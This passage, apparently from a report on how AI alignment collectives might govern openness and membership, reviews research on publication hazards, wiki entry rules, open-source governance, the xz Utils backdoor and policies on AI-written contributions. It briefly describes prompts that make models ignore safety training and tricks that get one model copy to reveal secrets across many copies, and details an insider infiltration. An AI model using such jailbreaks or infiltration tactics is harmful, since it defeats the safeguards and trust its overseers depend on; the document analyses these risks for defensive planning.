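| Does a good fix exist? | Usually, within weeks | Often only a partial one |
| Does the fix spread easily? | Yes, through automatic updates | Slowly, if people or institutions have to change their habits |

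Criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Detecting AI-generated material helps only up to a point, because attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. Publication may also do little for defenders if they are large technology companies that would have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications help attackers more than defenders.

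The account leaves out the general benefits of science and deals mainly with deliberate misuse, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish. Some alignment findings also fit the software analogy fairly well. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training, a company that runs the model only on its own servers can fix the problem for every user. But a developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A sensible rule would therefore consider who can fix the problem and how quickly, as well as how alarming the finding looks.

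### Openness and competition between developers

Publication can also do harm when nobody intends any. A developer that reads a rival's research can catch up without repeating the work, which Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard. On military research, Bostrom adds that secrets may leak faster as the gap between two countries widens. If the leader can't stay more than about one generation ahead, hurrying gives it no lasting advantage and only gets both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

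The same argument applies to AI companies. A company that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still be first. If open publication cuts its lead to three months, the same tests would put it behind, and its managers will be tempted to shorten them. The argument is strongest for findings that make models more capable. If a method only makes models safer, the leader loses little when rivals adopt it. But as the dispute over RLHF showed, researchers can't always tell whether a finding improves safety or capability.

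Secrecy can also speed up a race. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Bostrom notes that the fear was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unfounded. AI developers who can't see one another's work may also overestimate their rivals' progress.

### The case for openness

In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to discuss how openness could make AI safer. The resulting report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), gives several reasons why it might.

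One benefit of releasing a model's weights is that outside researchers can study how it works inside. Even partial access helps, such as access to the probability scores behind a model's outputs. Some companies' services don't return these scores, so outside testers can't calculate certain standard measures of accuracy. Outsiders with their own copy of a model can also publish unwelcome results without asking the developer's permission or worrying about losing access.

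Openness also allows people to share safety tools. François and colleagues found that developers were duplicating one another's work and that many tools didn't work together. Existing content filters mostly handled English text, which left gaps that users of other languages are well placed to notice. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, which builds and distributes open-source safety components so that small organisations don't have to make their own or rely on an AI company's.

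That independence lets a hospital that runs an open model with its own filters decide when to change them. If the hospital relied on a company's service instead, an unexpected update could change how the model behaves.

François and colleagues' best argument is that debates about openness focus on malicious people, although many of the most pressing risks come from careless use, unsuitable deployments and well-intentioned developers. If a transcription system invents medical details, no attacker benefits from the error, and almost everyone who reads about it would want to fix or avoid it. Restricting who can read about such failures mostly delays fixing them.

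The argument doesn't extend to every kind of finding. François and colleagues cite a US cybersecurity agency's view that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, an analogy that Shevlane and Dafoe question. François and colleagues also exclude highly capable attacks from the scope of their work, and some of the tools they list are restricted. Only people approved by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, can access its dataset of prompts known to generate child abuse images. François and colleagues regard the shortage of shared data as a gap, but publishing this dataset in full would plainly be worse. A collective could publish its detection software while keeping such data under controlled access.

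### AI systems that do research

Until recently, a dangerous paper was of little use to someone without years of training. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI systems that can plan and carry out research weaken this protection. In biology, much of the necessary skill comes from practice and never appears in print, but an AI system connected to an automated laboratory might supply it. They conclude that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some kinds of research. They also cite tests from 2023 and 2024 in which general language models added little biological risk beyond that of ordinary internet searches, but these are too old to be much of a guide to current systems.

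Such systems move both ends of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Publication becomes riskier because more people can apply a finding, and secrecy protects a finding for less time because more people can rediscover it. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be fastest in fields where computers can check the results, because physical experiments remain slow and expensive. Computers can check much of alignment research. An alignment collective would do better to use secrecy to gain time to prepare defences than to count on keeping a method hidden for years.

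AI agents also complicate the leak formula, because a hundred copies of one model share the same weaknesses and so aren't a hundred independent readers. A trick that persuades one copy to reveal a secret will probably work on the others, and an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. For AI agents that do AI research, Tomašev and colleagues recommend closed test environments without web access, which would also remove one route for leaks.

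For sensitive research in general, they suggest structured access, in which vetted users work with a system through an online service and never receive a copy. The operator checks identities, records what users do and can cut them off immediately. They see hardware as the best place to enforce such limits because computing power is harder to copy than algorithms or data. They acknowledge the objections that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access could speed up work on countermeasures.

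All the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, and a company like theirs could end up running such a service. The company would see what outside researchers were investigating and could withdraw their access. François and colleagues want to avoid this dependence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that international consortia might handle some high-risk subjects, but leave open how to organise them safely.

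## Statistical studies of communities that restricted or opened entry

Wikis are a good place to count the good contributors that an entry rule keeps out along with the bad, a number that researchers can't derive from theory. A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages, and its software records every edit, including those that other people later undo. Researchers can therefore compare good and bad contributions before and after a wiki tightens its rules.

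### When 136 wikis required accounts

Most wikis let people edit without an account, and vandals take advantage of this. Requiring everyone to register seems like a precaution that would put only a small burden on editors, since creating an account is quick and needn't reveal their real names.

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly began requiring accounts. All were on Wikia (now Fandom), a commercial host with many wikis about television programmes and video games. They compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after. They fitted a separate trend for each wiki and estimated how sharply activity departed from that trend when the rule took effect, so that a wiki's existing growth or decline wouldn't distort the result.

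Hill and Shaw counted an edit as bad if another editor reverted it, restoring the page to exactly its earlier state. They counted every other edit as good, whether it fixed a comma or added a whole page. To account for this difference in size, they also scored each edit by the number of words it added and how many of the next seven versions of the page each word remained in.

| Weekly figure for a typical wiki | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
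|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account holders who edited | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | +9% to +37% |
| Edits that others reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% | −83% to −69% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% | −45% to −21% |
| Score for lasting words | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −56% to −30% |

The rule stopped most bad edits, but the typical wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. Hill and Shaw put the figure at seven, but their estimates of 208 good edits and 34 bad ones give six. The gain in new accounts is doubtful, because it is not statistically significant when the analysis leaves out the largest wikis, and more wikis lost newcomers than gained them.

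Some of the missing edits were no loss, because reverting vandalism usually counts as a good edit and a wiki with less vandalism needs fewer reverts. But even if each of the 34 bad edits prevented had required a separate repair, the wiki would still have lost 174 other good edits, about five for each bad edit prevented.

Most surprisingly, the number of edits by existing account holders that others kept fell by about 37%, even though the rule didn't restrict these people. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that even poor edits by unregistered people prompt regular members to improve a page. Their method probably exaggerates the fall a little, because the weekly figures include people who joined just before the change but leave out everyone who joined after it. But a typical wiki gained fewer than seven new editors a week, so this is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

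A more serious weakness is that the wikis' administrators asked for the rule or agreed to it. If they acted during a wave of vandalism, bad edits might have fallen anyway. Hill and Shaw found no suitable comparison group, and they don't claim the results apply to wikis that never made the change. The effect varied, and the number of good edits rose on 50 of the 136 wikis. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether a calmer community would eventually attract more people.

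Still, Hill and Shaw cite similar evidence from elsewhere. Volunteers in a citizen science project classified over 60% more items when they didn't need accounts, and in an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study, asking people to register cut productivity by 25–30%.

### The Portuguese Wikipedia result

The main evidence against a large loss of good edits comes from Portuguese Wikipedia, whose editors voted to end unregistered editing from 4 October 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* compares the next nine months with the same months a year earlier. Its figures for good edits exclude edits by bots and edits that only undid someone else's.

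| Change from a year earlier | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits | −47% | −44% | −47% |
| Blocks imposed on users | −86% | −79% | −76% |
| Good edits, all pages | −1% | +2% | +6% |
| Good edits, content pages only | −3% | −7% | +1% |

Vandalism fell sharply here too, but the number of good edits hardly changed. In a survey of 19 editors, 14 supported the ban, and some said the site was calmer and they had more time to help newcomers. The survey probably didn't include people who had left because of the ban.

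Part of the disagreement may come from the method. Comparing one year with the next can't show what editors would have done without the ban. Editing across all Wikipedias rose by 13.5% in the first three months, so a flat figure for the Portuguese edition could hide a loss. The Foundation tried to forecast how many edits people would otherwise have made and found no statistical evidence of harm, but it called the trend unclear and warned against treating a single wiki as decisive.

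The sites also differ. Bayer (2021), in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, notes that the Foundation had built features to help newcomers that only people with accounts receive. Requiring an account on Wikipedia therefore also gives new editors access to help with their first edits. If that explains the Portuguese result, how much an entry rule harms a group depends partly on how the group treats people after they join.

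In the discussion of *Track metrics on Portuguese Wikipedia relating to IP-editing turn off* (Niharika, 2020), one participant used software that rates edits to estimate that the share of damaging ones had fallen from about 18% to 7% after the site banned editing without an account. Another replied with a hypothetical case that gives the same percentages. If 300 of 1,700 daily edits were damaging before the ban and 50 of 700 afterwards, the site would have avoided 250 damaging edits a day but lost 750 good ones. A collective that looks only at the average quality of what it accepts would see an improvement without noticing the good contributions it had lost.

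The software was also biased against unregistered editors. Other editors check their work more closely and so revert more of it, and the software learned from those decisions. A collective that used its past decisions to train an AI system to screen applicants could run into the same problem.

Reviewing contributions may discourage participation less than restricting who can contribute. Some Wikipedias use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits by new and unregistered users until an established editor approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) examined 17 language editions and found no clear change in the amount or quality of newcomers' work, and only a very small fall in the share who returned. It found some evidence that people without accounts contributed less. The system needs reviewers with spare time, and many research groups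 lack them.

Entry rules may also change which work gets done. In *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods*, Champion and Hill (2025) found that experienced contributors to English Wikipedia, including those without accounts, tend to work on pages whose quality is low relative to their popularity. A site that shuts out these contributors could lose work that its other members neglect.

### How Wikipedia lost good newcomers

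English Wikipedia continued to let people edit without registering, but its members became much quicker to reject newcomers' edits. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. One possible explanation was that later newcomers were worse editors.

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, tested whether newcomer quality had fallen by sampling 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Coders read each newcomer's first session of edits without seeing the date and judged whether the person was trying to help. The share judged to be trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady, so a drop in quality can't explain the later decline.

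The site's treatment of these well-meaning newcomers changed. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover.

Newcomers whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay, and rejection through semi-automated tools seemed to make them even less likely to. One such tool, Huggle, shows suspicious edits in a queue and lets the user reject each with a single click. When newcomers tried to discuss a rejected edit, Huggle users replied only 7% of the time, while people who rejected edits by hand replied more than half the time. However, the estimated effect of the tools on well-meaning newcomers is imprecise and only just statistically significant.

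Rejection in the first session also can't directly account for most of the decline. An extra 12% of well-meaning newcomers had an edit reverted, and at the earlier retention rate about a quarter of them would have stayed. Even if the reverts drove all of them away, retention would have fallen by only about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 14. Later rejections, deleted articles and increasingly complicated rules might explain some of the rest, but the study can't separate their effects from wider changes over time.

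TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the analysis on Wikia in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*. The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) explains that 769 large wikis followed the same path on average. Newcomers met more rejection as a wiki aged, and fewer of them stayed. These wikis declined in different years, which makes it unlikely that Facebook or smartphones caused the pattern.

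The replication by TeBlunthuis and colleagues was less thorough because it didn't sort newcomers by intention and Wikia had too few automated tools to test their effect. According to the University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, successful peer-produced websites tend to decline gradually after five to seven years. This pattern also makes it harder to tell cause from effect, since stricter rules may speed up the decline, but some communities may become stricter because they are already ageing.

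Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia's rules became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. They also reverted newer editors' changes to the rules more often than long-standing editors' changes. A community can therefore remain open to new contributors while making its rules harder for them to change.

### Do growing communities become oligarchies?

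The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that even democratic political parties come under the control of a few leaders as they grow, and that the leaders' interests diverge from the members'. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. One might expect wikis to be an exception, because adding an administrator takes no resources and the software doesn't limit their number.

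Shaw and Hill, who also did the study of account rules, tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*. They studied the largest 1% of Wikia's wikis by number of contributors, or 683 wikis after they removed faulty records. For each week, they measured whether a wiki added administrators, how much of the work on its policy pages administrators did, and how often administrators reverted experienced members. The last measure was meant to show leaders imposing their own preferences, so it excluded reverts of newcomers and likely vandals.

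All three measures moved in the direction Michels predicted. If a wiki's membership doubled and everything else in the model stayed the same, the odds of its adding an administrator in a given week fell by about 14%. Seattle Wiki, for example, kept gaining contributors until the data ended in 2010 but had added no administrators since late 2005.

The other two effects are tiny. Doubling the membership was associated with about 2% more administrator edits to policy pages and 3% more reverts of experienced members' edits. Shaw and Hill's text reports effects of 3% and 5% for each 1% rise in membership, but the coefficients in their table imply only 0.025% and 0.045%. They acknowledge that the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week.

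This is fair evidence that early leaders become entrenched, but weak evidence that they stop serving the members. A wiki might add no administrators because it already has enough, and an administrator who reverts an experienced member may be right. *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (Konieczny, 2009) followed how one Wikipedia policy developed and reached a more hopeful conclusion, finding many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy.

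*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias, which started in the same month and faced similar political pressures. For about a decade, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition, introduced far-right bias and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian edition largely avoided this. The study uses interviews to trace the difference partly to the Croatian edition's early reluctance to admit new people to positions of authority and its reliance on personal ties instead of formal procedures. Open editing didn't protect the Croatian edition, because the administrators decided which edits and editors stayed.

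*Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2018) studied player-run Minecraft servers. The successful ones had more rules and seemed to benefit from a strong administrator. But players can easily leave a badly run server, and a researcher who relies on a collective for restricted models or data has more to lose by leaving.

Elections can help, but a large majority may be weaker evidence than it looks. Wikipedia's editors vote on new administrators publicly and in sequence, so later voters can see earlier votes. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) argues that this inflates the winner's apparent support, because some voters repeat earlier judgements without scrutinising the candidate themselves. A research collective could avoid this by collecting votes privately and revealing them together.

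### Opening and closing access in science

Laboratory science is closer to alignment research in one important way, because its restrictions usually keep out trained researchers. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examines genetically engineered mice whose use the chemical company DuPont controlled through patents. Some were prone to cancer, and others carried a system called Cre-lox, which lets scientists switch genes off in chosen tissues. DuPont's terms limited sharing and gave it claims on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that let academic researchers use the mice much more freely.

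Murray and colleagues counted later citations of the papers that introduced these mice, and compared them with citations of papers about engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Follow-on research grew after access opened. Much of the growth came from researchers and institutions new to that line of work, and the topics became more varied. Opening access didn't appear to discourage scientists from creating new mice. Citations are an imperfect measure, since some laboratories may have already been using the mice without acknowledging it until the terms relaxed.

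Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied how restricting access to gene data affected later work. The company Celera sequenced human genes in competition with a public project that released its results freely. Celera charged commercial users and restricted redistribution, but it lost control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, which took two years at most. Williams found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%, and that the gap persisted after the data became free.

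The two sets of genes may have differed from the start, since the public project might have sequenced the more promising genes first. Williams checked this by following the same genes before and after Celera's control ended, and still found an effect. Patents on genes seem to have been less harmful. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important difference, on average, in later research. A patent limits the use of an invention but makes it public, whereas Celera's contracts also limited who could see and share the data.

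Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) examines a Second World War programme that restricted access to knowledge because it was dangerous, which was not the reason in either of the previous cases. The US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, many of them in fields such as radar and electronics. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

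Gross found that secrecy appeared to keep the technology out of public view, but it also held back commercial use and later inventions that might have built on the hidden ones. The affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The government chose which inventions to hide, so they weren't typical, although Gross compared them with others in similar fields. Gross also could not measure the value of what the secrecy prevented, such as an enemy copying a radar design. Wartime inventors faced legal penalties for talking, which few research collectives could impose.

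### What carries over to alignment research

The studies cover different layers of access. The work on account rules covers permission to contribute, the work on oligarchy covers governing, and the work on mice covers use. Celera's contracts and the wartime orders restricted reading as well as use. In most of the studies, a restriction also reduced useful work, with losses ranging from about a third of good edits on Wikia to almost nothing on Portuguese Wikipedia. Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest is a partial exception because fewer people submitted solutions under openness, though the best solution came from the open group.

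Hill and Shaw conclude that most communities should let people contribute without accounts. That conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of good to bad contributions. On the typical wiki they studied, good edits outnumbered bad ones by 14 to 1, so a rule that deterred 77% of the bad edits and 34% of the good ones still prevented far more good edits than bad. If an alignment forum received equal numbers of good and bad submissions, the same percentages would prevent more than two bad submissions for each good one lost. The Wikia changes all happened by 2012, long before AI tools could produce plausible research papers in bulk, and a forum today probably faces a higher proportion of bad submissions.

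Registration should deter fewer serious alignment researchers than it does wiki editors. Creating an account can take longer than correcting a comma, but it adds little to the month someone has spent on a paper. Alignment groups often ask for more, though, such as a publication record or a member's recommendation, and none of the wiki studies measured barriers that high. An able person whom such a rule excludes is also harder to replace than an editor who fixes typos, because few people can find the flaw in an argument that a model is safe.

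The harm from one bad act differs even more between Wikipedia and an alignment collective. Wikipedia's most active anti-vandalism bot typically undoes damage within five seconds. A subtly wrong alignment paper might take an expert hours to refute, and nobody can undo a leak. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit who may read dangerous results, but a much weaker reason to limit who may submit work, because a collective can accept a stranger's paper without sharing those results.

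Size also limits the comparison. The median wiki in Shaw and Hill's sample had 218 editors, and English Wikipedia had tens of thousands, while a confidential alignment group might have twenty members. In a group that small, turning away one person might make no difference or might deprive the group of its best critic, and an average over hundreds of wikis can't predict which. The group would also have too few cases to estimate the effect from its own record, but it could keep a list of the people it rejects and check a year or two later what they have published, to get some idea of whom its rule is keeping out.

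## How open-source foundations admit contributors and limit company influence

For decades, open-source software projects have used stricter entry rules than the wikis did, such as requiring a record of good work and a member's recommendation. Anyone may read and copy the code, so these projects control only who may change the official version and who runs the organisation behind it. Usually an outsider proposes a change, and a maintainer (someone with permission to alter the official code) reviews it and merges or rejects it. Companies rely on the software and employ many of the people who write it, so a project also has to decide how much say companies should have.

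### Apache: only individuals can be members

The Apache Software Foundation, a US charity formed in 1999, supports many separate software projects. Companies can donate resources to it, but only individuals can become members. They rise in steps:

1. Contributors send in code or documentation, or help people on the mailing lists. They have no role in governing.
2. Committers can change a project's code directly. The project's management committee votes them in and sets its own standard of merit, and a good record in one project may not count in another.
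3. Committee members run the project and vote on new committers. Some projects promote people to both positions at once. The foundation's board has to recognise new committee members before they take their seats.
4. Foundation members elect further members and the board, which appoints the committees.

According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Members* page, foundation members get no special influence over the code of projects in which they haven't earned a position.

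A board member writes in *How the Apache Software Foundation selects open source projects* that nobody can buy a board seat and that people's employers generally go unstated, because they don't matter. Not selling seats limits company influence, but ignoring employers is a weakness. If most of a project's committee works for one company, that company can steer the project without holding any formal position, and a rule that ignores employers won't reveal it. Promotion by merit may even help the company, since people it pays to work on the project full time can build a record faster than volunteers working evenings.

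### Debian: tests, sponsors and meetings in person

Debian is a volunteer project that combines thousands of separately written programs into a free operating system. *Managing the Boundaries of an 'Open' Project* (Ferraro and O'Mahony, 2009) traces how the project came to restrict membership, using interviews, mailing lists and records of who had met whom.

At first, people who could name the packages they wanted to work on usually got in. But every developer could upload anything to the shared archive, and as the project grew, members began to fear both sabotage and honest mistakes. One developer complained that newcomers were adding about 1,000 packages a year, along with more bugs, instead of helping to fix existing bugs. In October 1999 the project's elected leader stopped admitting developers, and the next one joined in April 2000.

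By then a committee had designed a new process. An applicant had to:

- meet an existing developer in person and show identification, so that the developer could vouch for the applicant's digital signature;
- find an existing developer to sponsor the application;
- show technical skill, knowledge of Debian's procedures and agreement with its principles, for example by explaining why a given licence doesn't count as free;
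- obtain a written recommendation from the member who managed the application.

By January 2009, 934 people had completed Debian's admission process, which could take six months or more. Once admitted, they could vote on resolutions and elect the leader. O'Mahony and Ferraro (2007) found in *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* that members gave their leaders formal authority but limited it by democratic means. Companies could sell copies of Debian, donate money and employ developers, but they had no vote.

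Debian's leader chose the committee, and Ferraro and O'Mahony tested what predicted who was on it in 2001. Developers who had met five more of their peers in person had 76% higher odds of being chosen. Those who maintained nine more packages, a similarly large difference, had odds more than a third higher. The meetings may not have been the cause, since people who travel to them may be more interested in administration. Still, the committee soon required every applicant to have a sponsor before applying, so no one could join without knowing an insider. Its head became Debian's leader the following year.

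Ferraro and O'Mahony call the result open but bounded, because newcomers could also become well connected. Geography limited who could do so. In 2009, 59 people in 23 countries were looking for someone to verify their identity, although 282 people in 39 countries were offering to do it, presumably because many of those looking lived too far from anyone offering.

### The Linux Foundation: board seats for companies

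The Linux Foundation is a US trade association that supports open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of Debian and many other operating systems. Under its *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024), each company in the top tier appoints one director, up to 20 in total. Companies in the middle tier jointly elect three directors, and those in the lowest tier elect one. The board may appoint up to five more, including one from a technical advisory board. If every seat is filled, member companies choose 24 of the 29 directors. KernelCI (2018), a kernel-testing project, listed the annual fees as $500,000 for the top tier, $100,000 for the middle and $5,000 to $20,000 for the lowest.

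Individuals who paid $99 a year could elect two of the Linux Foundation's directors until the foundation ended the arrangement in 2016, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* notes that the foundation made the change without an announcement or an official reason.

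The bylaws allow each company and its affiliates no more than two directors, and no more than one in the same tier. This prevents a single firm from taking over, but it doesn't stop several firms that want the same thing from doing so together. If AI companies governed an alignment collective this way, the limit would stop one of them from favouring its own products, but it wouldn't help if they all wanted weaker safety standards.

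Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and the maintainers of its various parts decide what goes into the kernel, so a seat on the Linux Foundation's board doesn't let a company change it. The foundation can still influence the kernel because it employs Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, as The Insider reports.

| | Apache | Debian | Linux Foundation and kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
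| Who may read the code | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who may propose changes | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who may accept them | Elected committers | Vetted developers | Maintainers |
| Who governs | Individual members, through an elected board | Developers, through votes and an elected leader | A board chosen mainly by companies, while maintainers control the code |
| Formal power of companies | None | None | Votes and board seats |
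| Likeliest route to capture | One employer's staff fill a project's committee | A well-connected circle controls admission | Companies with a common interest outvote everyone else |

Apache and Debian guard better against bought influence, because a company can gain votes only through people who earned them individually. The Linux Foundation's system, however, lets everyone see which companies hold power and how much. An alignment collective could get both benefits by admitting only individuals, recording their employers, and capping each employer's seats. There is little evidence that any of this works, though. Bylaws show who may vote but not how often a company gets the decisions it wants, and the loss of the Linux Foundation's individual seats in 2016 is the only clear case here of companies' share of power growing.

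### How an attacker earned trust at xz Utils

These systems give power to people who have done good work. An attacker exploited this in xz Utils, a small set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement to Lasse Collin, who maintained xz, and then sent more. From April 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited the work and that xz was an unpaid hobby. The accounts were probably fakes, since their email addresses appear nowhere else online. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. By December, Tan could merge code without anyone's approval (The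 Intercept, 2024).

In February 2024, 28 months after first contributing, Tan hid a backdoor in xz that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. It reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer from outside the project, found it while investigating something else, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Freund privately warned Debian and a security list for makers of Linux systems, then told the public the next day. Debian's tests and identity checks hadn't helped because they covered its own developers, not the people who wrote the software it packaged.

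A record of good work shows that someone is capable, but not what they will do once they have more power. An attacker can do good work just to be admitted. A longer trial period requires more of that work, but it also requires more from honest volunteers, and a well-funded attacker can keep it up more easily than they can. Meeting applicants in person, as Debian does, would have helped somewhat, because the attacker would have had to send a real person with identity documents.

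Two other precautions would have helped more. If several people had decided on Tan's promotion, fake accounts couldn't have secured it by wearing down one exhausted maintainer. If every release had needed a second person's approval, even from a trusted maintainer, Tan would have had to deceive someone else too, though a hurried reviewer might still have missed the well-hidden backdoor.

This is only one case, and the timeline describes it as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. Many maintainers have earned their positions in the same way and done no harm, though nobody knows how many attacks remain undiscovered. Infiltration would be harder to detect in a group that keeps secrets. Freund could find the backdoor because outsiders could run and examine the software, but an outsider would have nothing to notice if a newcomer spent two years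 earning a place in a confidential alignment group in order to copy its findings.

### The removal of Russian maintainers from Linux

In October 2024 Kroah-Hartman removed eleven people from the kernel's list of maintainers and reviewers, citing only "various compliance requirements". Ten of the eleven had email addresses ending in .ru, and kirr (2024), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, showed that nobody with such an address remained on the list.

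Biscuit (2024) submitted a change to restore the names, objecting that nobody had reviewed the removal in public and that it had arrived among unrelated changes. Biscuit also asked where the requirements were written down, who was responsible for them and who might be removed next. Torvalds (2024) refused to reverse the decision, blamed Russian trolls for much of the protest, and said that the requirements didn't come only from the United States.

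The next day another kernel developer, Bottomley (2024), gave a proper explanation in a message to Serge Semin, one of the people removed. He apologised for how the project had handled the matter and said the legal advice was that nobody could be on the maintainers list if their employer was under US Treasury sanctions or belonged to a company that was. Semin's employer was under sanctions, and the project couldn't ignore US law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. In a farewell letter, Semin wrote that the removal sent a bad signal to newcomers and had destroyed any motivation to keep volunteering.

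The rule was clear once Bottomley stated it, but the project seems to have applied it crudely. Other commenters on LWN pointed out that huge numbers of Russians use mail.ru addresses, which don't identify their employers, and that one of the removed addresses used a personal domain. One of the eleven, Abylay Ospan, was back on the list by early November. In effect, the project removed people first and let them prove afterwards that the rule didn't apply to them. In December geert (2024), also writing on LWN, was still waiting for a public statement, a documented procedure and a public apology.

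The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (29 January 2025) explains that people can break US sanctions without knowing it, and that the rules also cover companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. A project can probably accept an unsolicited fix from a sanctioned company's employee, because existing code counts as information. But discussing how to improve the fix might count as providing a service to the company. This is the foundation's interpretation, since the US Treasury had issued no clear guidance on open source.

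People who work for a sanctioned company can therefore still read the code and send in finished work, but they can't join discussions or hold a position. Excluding them from discussions would be a bigger loss in alignment research, where much of a group's value comes from arguing over unfinished ideas. Moving elsewhere may not help, because the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and China have their own sanctions. Before it admits anyone, an international collective should find out which employers its members can't work with. It should publish the rule along with a way to contest mistakes.

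### Rules on AI-written contributions

In 2025 and 2026, the pressure on open-source projects came from the volume of submissions. AI tools can write a plausible change in seconds, but Yang, He and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond Banning AI* that this doesn't make changes any easier to review. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), the data-transfer project curl stopped paying rewards for security reports after a surge of AI-written ones that each took hours to check.

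Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for submissions that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, of which maintainers had merged 11. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 335 in July. The submissions went to only 76 projects, two of which received 42% of them. These figures understate the problem because many projects don't mark submissions this way, but part of the rise may come from the word's growing popularity. They also summarise a study of 294 projects that found that submissions rose in 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell, especially for one-time contributors.

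Most projects with written rules on AI haven't banned it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies from popular projects and well-known organisations:

| Rule on AI-assisted contributions | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 83% |
| Forbids it | 15% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as review or testing | 67% |
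| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 49% |
| Holds the human contributor responsible | 43% |

Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against slop in these policies. The most common were closing poor submissions with little or no review (91), banning people (39) and forbidding AI agents that act without supervision (26). Only nine restricted newcomers or outsiders, and three stopped accepting outside submissions.

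The stricter projects have tried several kinds of barrier. Godot Engine (2026), which makes software for building video games, requires contributors with three or fewer merged submissions to get permission before they propose new features or major restructuring. Ghostty, a terminal program, is moving to an invitation-only system, and its policy is to put people who submit slop on a public list that other projects can use. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all outside submissions, according to the blog post *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. RedMonk reports that tldraw's founder had discovered contributors were feeding his own careless AI-written bug reports to their AI tools and submitting the results.

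Nobody seems to have measured whether these rules work. Hora and colleagues offer their data for that purpose, but most of the policies are very recent. They tracked 92 stand-alone policy files. Projects created 84 of these files in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92.

Raskin and colleagues' figures suggest limits to bans, submission caps and disclosure rules. The 1,786 submissions came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had sent only one. Even if every project had banned each author after a first offence, the bans would have prevented at most 712 submissions, or 40%. A cap on submissions per person, such as arXiv's, also wouldn't stop people who submit only once. Disclosure rules may not catch much slop either, since authors disclosed AI use from the start in only 14% of submissions, although people who disclosed it may have been less likely to be flagged.

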